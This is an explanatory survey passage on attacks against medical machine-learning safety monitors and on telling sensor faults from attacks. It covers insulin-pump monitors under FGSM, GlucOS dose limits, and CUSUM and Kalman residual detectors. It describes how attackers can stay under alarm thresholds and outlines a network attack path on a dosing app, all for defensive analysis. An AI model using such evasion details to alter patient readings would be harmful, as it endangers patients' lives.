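Most of the glucose experiments test only an attack, but Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) tested both random noise and an attack on the same safety monitors in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used 20 patient profiles and two simulated insulin systems, each with its own controller and patient simulator, and ran 8,800 simulations of each system.

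The monitor reads sensor data and the controller's latest commands, then predicts whether the commands will lead to dangerously high or low glucose. If so, it can stop the commands before they reach the pump. The researchers trained two neural networks to do this. One is an LSTM that reads six time steps (30 minutes), and the other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without memory.

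They perturbed the inputs in two ways:

- *Noise.* They added random Gaussian errors to the sensor data, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 times that of the data.
- *Attack.* They used FGSM with steps between 0.01 and 0.2, and changed both the sensor data and the commands that the monitor reads.

In one system, noise reduced the LSTM's F1 score by 36.8% and the MLP's by 9.1%. In the other system, the LSTM's score fell less, and the MLP's score rose as the noise increased. That MLP had been missing many hazards, and noise made it raise more alarms, some of which were correct. The precision of its alarms fell, however, so the higher score doesn't mean that the noise was harmless.

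FGSM reduced the F1 scores of both networks in both systems. In one example, the controller ordered the pump to keep its current insulin rate. The monitor classified this command as unsafe with 93.39% confidence, but after a very small change to the input, it classified the command as safe with 99.98% confidence.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how many predictions changed, whether or not they had been correct. In both systems, FGSM changed more predictions than noise did. An attack designed on a substitute network changed at most 23% of the LSTM's predictions. They report that this is 2.04 times less than under a direct attack, which implies about 47% for an attacker who knows the model.

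### Building safety rules into the monitor

The researchers then gave the networks some medical knowledge during training. They wrote 12 rules for unsafe commands. One says that when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, any command other than stopping insulin is unsafe. Another says that stopping insulin is unsafe when glucose is above its target. The training loss became

loss = ordinary loss + w · |y − r|,

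where y is the network's prediction, r is 1 if any rule classes the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets the importance of the rules. The network pays a penalty when it disagrees with the rules, but it can still do so if the data give it a strong enough reason.

Averaged across networks and systems, this training reduced the share of changed predictions by up to 22.2% under noise and 54.2% under FGSM. One possible reason is that the rules depend on broad facts, such as whether glucose is below 70 or falling, and small changes to the readings rarely alter these. The improvement had a cost on clean data, as the F1 scores show:

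| Monitor | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules helped the MLP but lowered the LSTM's score in both systems, so the paper's claim of robustness without a loss of accuracy holds only for the MLP. The defence also assumes small perturbations. An attacker who could replace a reading of 65 with 180, as in the OhioT1DM attack, would make the rules themselves give the wrong answer.

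The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a deliberate attack from that of the attacker's wider access. Noise affected only the sensors, while FGSM could also change the commands the monitor was checking. FGSM also perturbs each input separately, and the paper describes no step to keep overlapping windows consistent. An attacker who had to give each reading the same value in every window would probably do less damage.

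### Why a deliberate change does more damage

In a linear model like the loan example, random errors partly cancel, while an attacker's changes all add up. The size of the difference depends on the number of inputs and their weights. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Add independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ to every input. The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the change in the score a variance of σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The typical change is the square root of this:

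noise: σ‖w‖₂.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can, as before, change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

attack: ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If all n weights have the same size c, then ‖w‖₁ is nc and ‖w‖₂ is √n · c. With σ equal to ε, the attack therefore moves the score √n times as far as noise typically does. A nine-second ECG with 300 samples per second has 2,700 values, so the ratio is about 52. For six glucose readings, it is only about 2.4.

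Suppose each of the six readings has a weight of 1, and both σ and ε are 10 mg/dL. Noise typically moves the score by about 24, and an attack moves it by 60. Gaussian noise would move the score by 60 or more in the harmful direction in about 0.7% of windows. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 windows a day, so noise would match the attack about twice a day. On the ECG, noise would have to deviate by 52 standard deviations to match the attack, which in practice never happens. Precise control over the input therefore helps an attacker much less when the model has only a few inputs.

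Several things can change the ratio:

- *Unequal weights.* A glucose model may rely mostly on the latest reading. If that reading has a weight of 5 and the other five have weights of 1, the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.8. If only one reading matters, the ratio is 1.
- *Errors that depend on each other.* A faulty sensor may read 10 mg/dL too high for half an hour. With six equal positive weights, this moves the score by 60, exactly as far as the attack. But if the model uses only the difference between the latest and oldest readings, the error cancels out, while an attacker could raise one reading and lower the other.
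- *Limits on the attacker.* Rules about smoothness, timing or consistency can prevent the attacker from choosing the best direction for every value.
- *Models that aren't linear.* A neural network behaves like a linear model only for small enough changes. Whether a change in the score alters the prediction also depends on how close the score was to the threshold.

The formula also shows how much access to commands may have mattered in the monitor experiment. If the monitor reads six sensor values and six commands, all with equal weights, and σ equals ε, an attack on all 12 inputs would move the score 4.9 times as far as noise on the six sensor values. An attack on the sensor values alone would move it half as far as the attack on all 12.

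The attack and the noise also differed in size. Zhou and colleagues don't give a unit for the FGSM step. If it is in standard deviations, like the noise, the strongest attack was only a fifth as large as the strongest noise. A linear model would then need 25 equally weighted inputs for the attack to shift its output as much as the noise did. The monitor may have had that many, because it reads several variables at each of the six time steps, but its non-linear behaviour may also have helped the attack. A cleaner test would apply the noise and the attack to the same inputs, and add a control that moves each input up or down by ε at random.

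### Limiting the dose

A model's error harms the patient only if the system acts on it, so another defence is to limit how much insulin the model can deliver. GlucOS, an open-source insulin system for the iPhone, does this with a simple controller whose calculations doctors and patients can follow. The design assumes that all correct dosing methods deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because that amount depends mostly on what the person eats. A predictive model can improve the timing of doses, but it should not need to deliver more insulin over that period.

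Every five minutes, the simple controller and the predictive model each calculate a dose. GlucOS compares their total doses over the past three hours and lets the predictive model's total exceed the controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without food. For someone who needs one unit an hour, the limit is three units. Once the predictive model reaches this limit, GlucOS reduces the model's doses to stay within it.

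Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a malicious model that output ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the share of time that patients' glucose spent in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL fell from 88.44% to zero; with the limit, it fell to 78.22%. With a non-malicious model, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 93.49% to 92.88% for adults and from 85.23% to 82.38% for adolescents.

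GlucOS also compares measured glucose changes with those expected from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, it stops insulin. If this continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. It also fits a line through the last 20 minutes of readings and sends a predictive alert if glucose is likely to be too low within 15 minutes. Six people used only these predictive alerts for two months and spent less time with low glucose than before. One person has used the full system for insulin delivery.

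These protections would not stop the attack on the OhioT1DM forecasts. GlucOS assumes that the sensor readings are genuine, and both the simple controller and the predictive model use them, so a false high reading would raise both doses and the limit. The alerts use the same readings, so an attacker who kept reporting high glucose could hide a dangerous fall. The user might still feel ill or check with a finger-prick test, whose result the attacker in the OhioT1DM study couldn't change.

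GlucOS can, however, limit the damage from an attack that uses true readings. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that chooses the amount of carbohydrate in a meal so that the customer's real glucose follows a path that misleads the predictive model. This is a problem-space attack because it changes the customer's glucose itself. The simple controller still receives correct readings and limits the extra insulin.

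### Using recall reports to find weak connections

To protect the readings, one must find every connection through which someone could change them. The maker of a dosing app may not know which sensor, phone or router a patient will use. Mitra and colleagues therefore search public records of recalls, adverse events and software vulnerabilities for each component a device can connect to.

The recall records show that the concern is realistic. One recall, in the highest risk category, involved a possible security flaw in the remote controllers of insulin pumps with more than 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery. A third involved the Dario glucose app, because some versions could record the same reading twice. This ordinary software error could also mislead a model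 designed for one reading at each moment.

The researchers turn such records into possible attacks by mapping how data move between the components, looking up known flaws in each one, and asking a language model to write out the steps an attacker would take. For d-Nav, an authorised app that recommends insulin doses, the method produced a nine-step attack. The attacker enters the patient's home network through an unpatched router, intercepts glucose readings on their way to the cloud, and changes them so that the app recommends too much insulin. The researchers did not carry out the attack. Their method lists possible paths even if an existing safeguard would block them, so a manufacturer would still have to check each one.

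Adverse event reports are more useful for learning how devices fail than how attackers behave. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse events reported between 2015 and 2024 for medical devices that use machine learning. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. Around 60.7% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed diagnoses. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. A manufacturer can therefore use recall data to identify connections that have failed or have known flaws, but not to estimate how likely anyone is to exploit them.

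## Telling a faulty sensor from an attacked one

Most wrong readings from medical devices are not caused by an attacker, but a fault and an attack can produce the same false number. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* that faults follow the laws of physics and depend on the equipment, whereas an attacker designs a change for its effect. For example, as the gel under an electrode dries out, the signal drifts in the same way whichever classifier processes it, but an attacker who learns that the classifier has changed can compute a new perturbation.

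### What each fault leaves in the signal

Engineers group sensor faults by the shape of the error.

| Fault | Trace it leaves | Possible cause in a body recording |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The error grows or wanders slowly | Breathing, or electrode gel drying out |
| Bias | Every reading is wrong by about the same amount | Poor calibration |
| Spike | A few readings jump, then return to normal | A knock to an electrode |
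| Stuck value | The same number repeats | Software that keeps resending the last reading |
| Loss of precision | Readings scatter widely around the true value | Muscle activity, or a dirty electrode contact |
| Lost data | A gap or a run of zeros | A detached electrode or a dropped wireless link |

Several faults often occur together. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) describes three kinds of ECG noise: slow baseline wander from breathing and movement, fast interference from involuntary muscle contractions, and noise from disturbed contact between skin and electrode. A moving patient may cause all three at once.

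Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, write a faulty reading as

s′ = s + b + ε,

where s is the normal reading, b is a constant bias and ε is random noise with a mean of zero. Over many readings, the bias changes the mean but not the variance, while the noise raises the variance and barely affects the mean. If a signal has a mean of 100 and a variance of 25, a bias of 10 changes the mean to 110, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the variance to 50. A model that uses only the mean is therefore largely safe from noise. An attacker who knew this would add a bias instead, but a loose contact produces noise whatever the model uses.

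### How classifiers cope with natural noise

Venton, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021), using ECGs from 2,678 people who had atrial fibrillation, a depressed ST segment or a healthy heart. They filtered the recordings, then added real noise from a public collection, including baseline wander and electrode movement. The amplitude of the combined noise was about 32% to 56% of the ECG's, far larger than that of the perturbations in the digital ECG attacks.

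The researchers converted each ECG into one of two kinds of picture, an attractor or a scalogram, and retrained an image network to classify it. An attractor shows the shape of the heartbeats but not the heart rate, and a scalogram shows how strong each frequency is over time. Without added noise, the network's F1 score was 0.70 for attractors and 0.79 for scalograms.

When a network trained on clean ECG recordings classified noisy ones, the drop in its F1 score depended on the type of noise. Baseline wander lowered the score by less than 0.04, while the other types lowered it by about 0.1 for scalograms and nearly 0.2 for attractors. Classification worsened most for healthy ECGs, which suggests that noise can make a healthy heart look ill. When a network trained on noisy recordings classified clean ones, its F1 score fell by less than 0.05.

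Two newer tests got different results for baseline wander. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports that it barely affected a heartbeat classifier, whose F1 score over all beats fell from 0.848 to 0.843 at the strongest level. In *TRACE* (2026), baseline wander was the only one of three faults that changed the ranking of models trained in the same way, and it left some models with F1 scores as low as 23%. TRACE used stronger wander, with half the power of the ECG, which was twice the strongest level in DeepArrhythmia. TRACE also added it after preprocessing, so any filter in that stage could not have removed it.

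For EEG, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned publicly available foundation models on clean recordings, then tested them on recordings with added noise or with channels set to zero, as can happen when an electrode fails. The table gives the average loss of balanced accuracy over eight datasets, in percentage points. In the dropout tests, each channel had a 50% chance of being set to zero.

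| Model | Strong white noise | Failed channels set to zero | Failed channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 6.3 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 to 20.1 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| REVE | 11.9 to 20.1 | 6.8 | – |

In the paper, BrainOmni coped best with noise about 1.8 times as large as the EEG, but it lost the most performance when channels went to zero. Most of that loss disappeared when the software left the failed channels out of the input, so the zeros did more harm than the missing information. A system that can recognise a dead electrode should therefore remove its channel instead of passing on a flat line.

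Detecting problems from a model's internal representations is harder. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) changed the electrode layout and compared the effects on the models' internal representations and accuracy. A large change in the representation did not always come with a comparable loss of accuracy, and accuracy sometimes fell while the representation stayed stable. An alarm that monitors only the representation could therefore miss a harmful fault or react to a harmless one.

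### Training on faults that can happen

Adams and colleagues point out that adversarial training has a drawback as preparation for sensor faults, because attack methods select the examples that affect the model most, and a real sensor may be unable to produce them. The team simulated common faults instead and released a program that adds drift, bias, stuck values, noise and missing output to recordings.

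Their experiments don't test the argument directly. The experiments added bias or noise to the training data of a model that monitors a hydraulic machine, then tested the model on clean data, with no adversarial training for comparison. A fault in any one of the 17 sensors had little effect because the other sensors supplied similar information. A patient with a single glucose sensor has no other sensors to make up for a fault.

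The ECG results are better evidence that training on realistic faults helps, because training on recorded noise protected Venton and colleagues' network against that noise. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on corrupted signals and recordings with missing leads, and it ranked first or second across a range of signal conditions on the PTB-XL dataset. Neither study shows that such training would stop an attacker, who can look for changes the training didn't cover.

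### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Most fault and attack detectors start by predicting what the sensor should report. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual. If a model predicts a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and the sensor reports 150 mg/dL, the residual is 40 mg/dL.

In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) make the prediction with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the system with each new measurement. Their equations represent both faults and attacks with one symbol, which stands for an unknown amount added to the reading. They compare two ways to decide when the residual is too large.

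The chi-squared test evaluates each moment separately. For a single sensor, it divides the squared residual by the residual's normal variance and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a fixed limit. It catches spikes but can miss a small error that persists.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. *KnowSafe* (2023), a safety system for simulated insulin pumps, uses this version:

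Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |residualₜ| − b).

The alarm sounds when the sum S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b should be larger than the average residual of a working sensor, or S will keep growing until it causes a false alarm.

Suppose b is 8 mg/dL, and τ and the limit for a single-reading test are both 30. If a sensor develops a bias that makes every residual 12, the single-reading test never raises an alarm. In the CUSUM, S grows by 4 with each reading and reaches 32 at the eighth, which raises an alarm within 40 minutes.

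An attacker who knows these settings can avoid triggering an alarm. The single-reading test allows the attacker to keep every residual at 30 indefinitely. The CUSUM allows one residual of 38, which brings S to 30, but the attacker must then keep the residual at 8 or less. Murguia and Ruths calculate the harm that such "zero-alarm" attacks can do to a system. A detector that never raises an alarm can still be useful if it limits the attacker to smaller changes.

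The residual can be small even when the error is large. If the prediction depends on earlier readings, a false reading also shifts the next prediction. An attacker who changes the readings slowly may therefore shift the predictions too, which keeps the residual small.

In KnowSafe's simulations of stealthy attacks, sudden, large changes could last only a few readings before detection, and small, persistent ones did not alter the insulin dose enough to create danger. When an attacker had compromised the sensor and the patient ignored the alarms, the system rebuilt the missing values from earlier trusted readings. It then prevented 88.7% of the hazards, compared with 92.8% when the sensor was sound.

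KnowSafe's simulator represents both accidents and attacks with the same changes, such as repeating the last glucose reading or adding 32 or 64 mg/dL. Its detector can learn to detect wrong readings from these data, but not to tell whether an accident or an attack caused them.

### When the patient has changed

An accurate reading can also produce a large residual. Glucose rises after a meal, and a detector without information about the meal may attribute the rise to the sensor. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues call this a key challenge in detecting attacks on glucose sensors. They use a Kalman filter and a chi-squared test, with a program that estimates meals and a threshold that changes over time. *Real-Time Model-Based Fault Detection of Continuous Glucose Sensor Measurements* (2017) also combines a Kalman filter with a model of meals, but to detect faults rather than attacks. KnowSafe's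 simulations didn't have this problem because they contained no new meals or exercise.

The same problem affects programs that screen ECGs for noise. The model in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) accepted as clean 98.2% of recordings from people with normal rhythms and 2.2% of pure noise. It accepted 76.9% of the recordings in a database of arrhythmias, and 51.2% of those with the rarer abnormal rhythms. Some of the rejected recordings may have been noisy, but the model made most of its mistakes when the heartbeat had an unusual shape. A monitor that discarded every recording the model rejected could lose the heartbeats a doctor most needs to see.

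### Allowing for brief faults

Healthy sensors also make occasional errors, as a GPS receiver does in a tunnel. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses three numbers to define the errors a detector should tolerate: an error bound, a window length, and how many readings in a window may have errors above the bound. For a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes, the detector might tolerate two errors above 10 mg/dL in a window of 12 readings. Two such errors in an hour would then count as a transient fault, and a third would raise suspicion.

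Nobody knows the true value while the system is running, so Park and colleagues compare sensors that measure the same thing. If two sensors each have an error bound of 10 and their readings differ by more than 20, at least one must be outside its bound. The detector collects these disagreements over time to find the sensor that exceeds its limits.

An attacker can avoid detection by imitating a transient fault, but only by limiting the attack to a few false readings in each window. Sending more false readings does more damage but risks detection. A sensor with permanent physical damage also exceeds these limits, so the method can separate brief errors from lasting ones but cannot fully separate accidents from attacks.

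### Checking an ECG against blood pressure

People rarely wear two sensors of the same type, so *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (Cai and Venkatasubramanian, 2018) compares two different signals from the same heart. Each tall spike in the ECG normally comes just before a peak in blood pressure. If someone replaces the ECG signal but not the blood pressure signal, the two no longer match.

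Their detector works as follows:

1. It takes three seconds of both signals and rescales each to run from 0 to 1.
2. It plots one signal against the other, with blood pressure on the horizontal axis and the ECG on the vertical. Each heartbeat traces a loop.
3. It lays a grid of 50 by 50 cells over the plot and records a 1 in every cell that the curve enters and a 0 elsewhere.
4. It reconstructs this image twice, once from patterns typical of the user's genuine signals and once from patterns typical of mismatched signals.
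5. It raises an alarm if the mismatched patterns reproduce the image better.

The patterns come from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of images varies. The detector keeps ten patterns for each class. Training uses ten minutes of the user's own signals, plus the same blood pressure paired with other people's ECGs.

The researchers built a detector for each of 33 people, 21 of whom had arrhythmias, and tested each detector on 25 minutes of later data. The attacks used ECGs from the other people in the group, from 64 people outside it, or from a program that imitated the person's own heartbeat.

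| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine ECG | False alarm | 3.78% |
| ECG from another person in the group | Missed attack | 0.47% |
| ECG from an outsider | Missed attack | 1.14% |
| Synthetic ECG, user's normal heart rate | Missed attack | 1.77% |
| Synthetic ECG, altered heart rate | Missed attack | 1.31% |

The detector makes a decision every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. Its false-alarm rate of 3.78%, which Cai and Venkatasubramanian describe as low, therefore produces about 45 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of them, though false alarms may cluster when the patient moves. The researchers also left out the first 15 minutes of each recording because that period contained many artefacts, so the rate could be higher in daily use.

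The attacks were fairly easy to detect in one respect, because another person's heartbeats almost never line up with the user's pulse, and neither does a separately generated synthetic ECG. A small adversarial perturbation leaves the user's own heartbeats in place. If an ECG spans 1 millivolt, each cell of the grid is 0.02 millivolts high. The smooth perturbation of Han and colleagues, at no more than 0.01 millivolts, would then move the curve by at most half a cell, and the detector would probably miss it.

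The method also assumes that the blood-pressure sensor is trustworthy. Replaying both signals together would defeat the method, as a similar replay defeated the heart-rate alarms in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*. A detached ECG electrode or a faulty blood-pressure sensor would also break the match between the signals. The detector's only classes are "genuine" and "altered", so it would label the ECG as altered in either case.

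### When the data can't identify the cause

For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers and engineers who work with industrial control systems, and 18 had no method for telling an attack from a fault. The paper also gives an example from a model water network, where a statistical detector could not distinguish pressure readings during a simulated attack from those during a similar fault.

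Ahmed and colleagues suggest that timing might help tell a fault from an attack, because faults are often abrupt and brief, while an attacker needs time to do serious damage. Such clues work only against an attacker who ignores them, and they fail for slow faults, such as a drying electrode. If an attacker records a real fault and adds the same error to another signal, the readings match what the fault would have produced, so any program that sees only those readings must give the same answer in both cases.

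Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, work out when the data do contain enough information. They study attacks on actuators, the parts that carry out commands, such as an insulin pump. An unexpected influence η on the system equals Bα if it comes from an attack and Ef if it comes from a fault. The matrix B describes how the actuators affect the system, E describes how faults affect it, and α and f are the sizes of the two influences. The method compares two distances:

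M = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault).

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. In the paper's example, an attack changes the system's two variables in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault changes them in the ratio 2 to 5. If the estimated influence is (2, 5), it lies on the fault line and about 3.05 from the attack line, so M is about 3.05 and the method reports a fault. An influence of (3, 2) gives an M of about −2.04, which indicates an attack.

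An attack can imitate a fault perfectly only if the attacker can produce the same effect as the fault. The paper's formula for a "fault-mimicking" attack, α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalised inverse of B, omits this condition. For any fault, the formula gives the closest imitation the attacker can produce, which may still be distinguishable from the fault.

Roy and Dey assume that the sensors are accurate and measure every variable, and that a fault and an attack never occur together. These assumptions don't hold when the sensor itself is in doubt. On a single sensor, a fault and an attack both add an amount to the same reading, so every possible fault is also a possible attack, both distances are zero, and M is always zero.

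Comparing signals from several sensors can help tell a fault from an attack. Lead I of an ECG is the voltage at the left arm minus that at the right arm, and lead III is the left leg minus the left arm. If a bad contact adds 0.1 millivolts at the left arm, lead I rises by 0.1 and lead III falls by 0.1, while lead II, which doesn't use the left arm, doesn't change. A change to lead I alone can't come from an electrode, so it must have arisen later, in the electronics, the software or the file. An attacker who can edit all the leads can avoid detection by this check by changing them the way a bad contact would.

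Other evidence has to come from outside the readings:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | A reading altered on its way to the app | A false signal injected before the sensor digitises it |
| The sensor's own stored readings | A difference from the app's copy | Altered sensor software |
| Device and network logs | An unknown connection or update | An intruder who can edit the logs |
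| A second sensor | That one of the readings is wrong | Whether the cause was an accident |

Taheri and colleagues apply the second kind of evidence to control systems by estimating the system's state at both ends of the communication link and comparing the results. A broken sensor sends the same wrong value to both ends, while an attacker on the link makes the values differ. The comparison works only if the attacker doesn't control every channel between the two ends.

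### Why most alarms will still be faults

Even a detector that reacts much more strongly to attacks will mostly find faults if attacks are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 faults for every attack, and an alarm is 20 times as likely during an attack as during a fault. For example, it might sound in 90% of attacks and 4.5% of faults. Among 1,000 faults and one attack, the expected numbers are 45 alarms from faults and 0.9 from the attack. The chance that a given alarm means an attack is

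0.9 / (45 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If sensor faults are about 1,000 times as common as attacks, an alarm must be about 1,000 times as likely under an attack as under a fault for the two causes to be equally probable. If the attacker copies a fault so well that the alarm is equally likely in both cases, the chance that it came from an attack is only about 0.1%.

Nobody knows the true ratio of faults to attacks for medical sensors, and it varies between patients and devices. The risk of attack is higher for a person with a known enemy or a pump with a published security flaw. The calculation also leaves out alarms caused by real changes in the patient, and including them would lower the 2% further.

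### Replacing the sensor or distrusting the channel

Whether a sensor is faulty or attacked, the first response is to stop acting on its readings. A person with diabetes can do a finger-prick test before taking insulin, and a nurse can check the pulse by hand. The next step depends on the cause. A faulty sensor needs repair or replacement. If someone is altering readings on the wireless link, a new sensor will use the same link, so the user has to stop trusting it and the manufacturer has to secure the link.

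Ahmed and colleagues' interviewees described a similar difference in how industrial plants respond to faults and attacks. After a fault, a plant usually keeps running while staff carry out maintenance, but after an attack it may shut down for hours. Mistaking a fault for an attack can therefore cause an expensive stoppage, while the opposite mistake leaves the attacker in place. Shutting down an insulin pump is itself dangerous, because the patient then needs another way to get insulin.

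Replacing the sensor can also help tell a fault from an attack. Suppose the same alarm returns on a new sensor after 1% of faults, but after every attack on the link. A returning alarm is then 100 times as likely under an attack, which raises the chance of an attack from about 2% to about 67%. A problem with the patient's skin or an undiagnosed illness could also make the alarm return, so 1% is an optimistic assumption. Replacement is cheap and fixes most faults, so it is a sensible second step after an independent check. If the alarm returns, the user has a reason to disconnect the link and keep the device's logs for an investigator.
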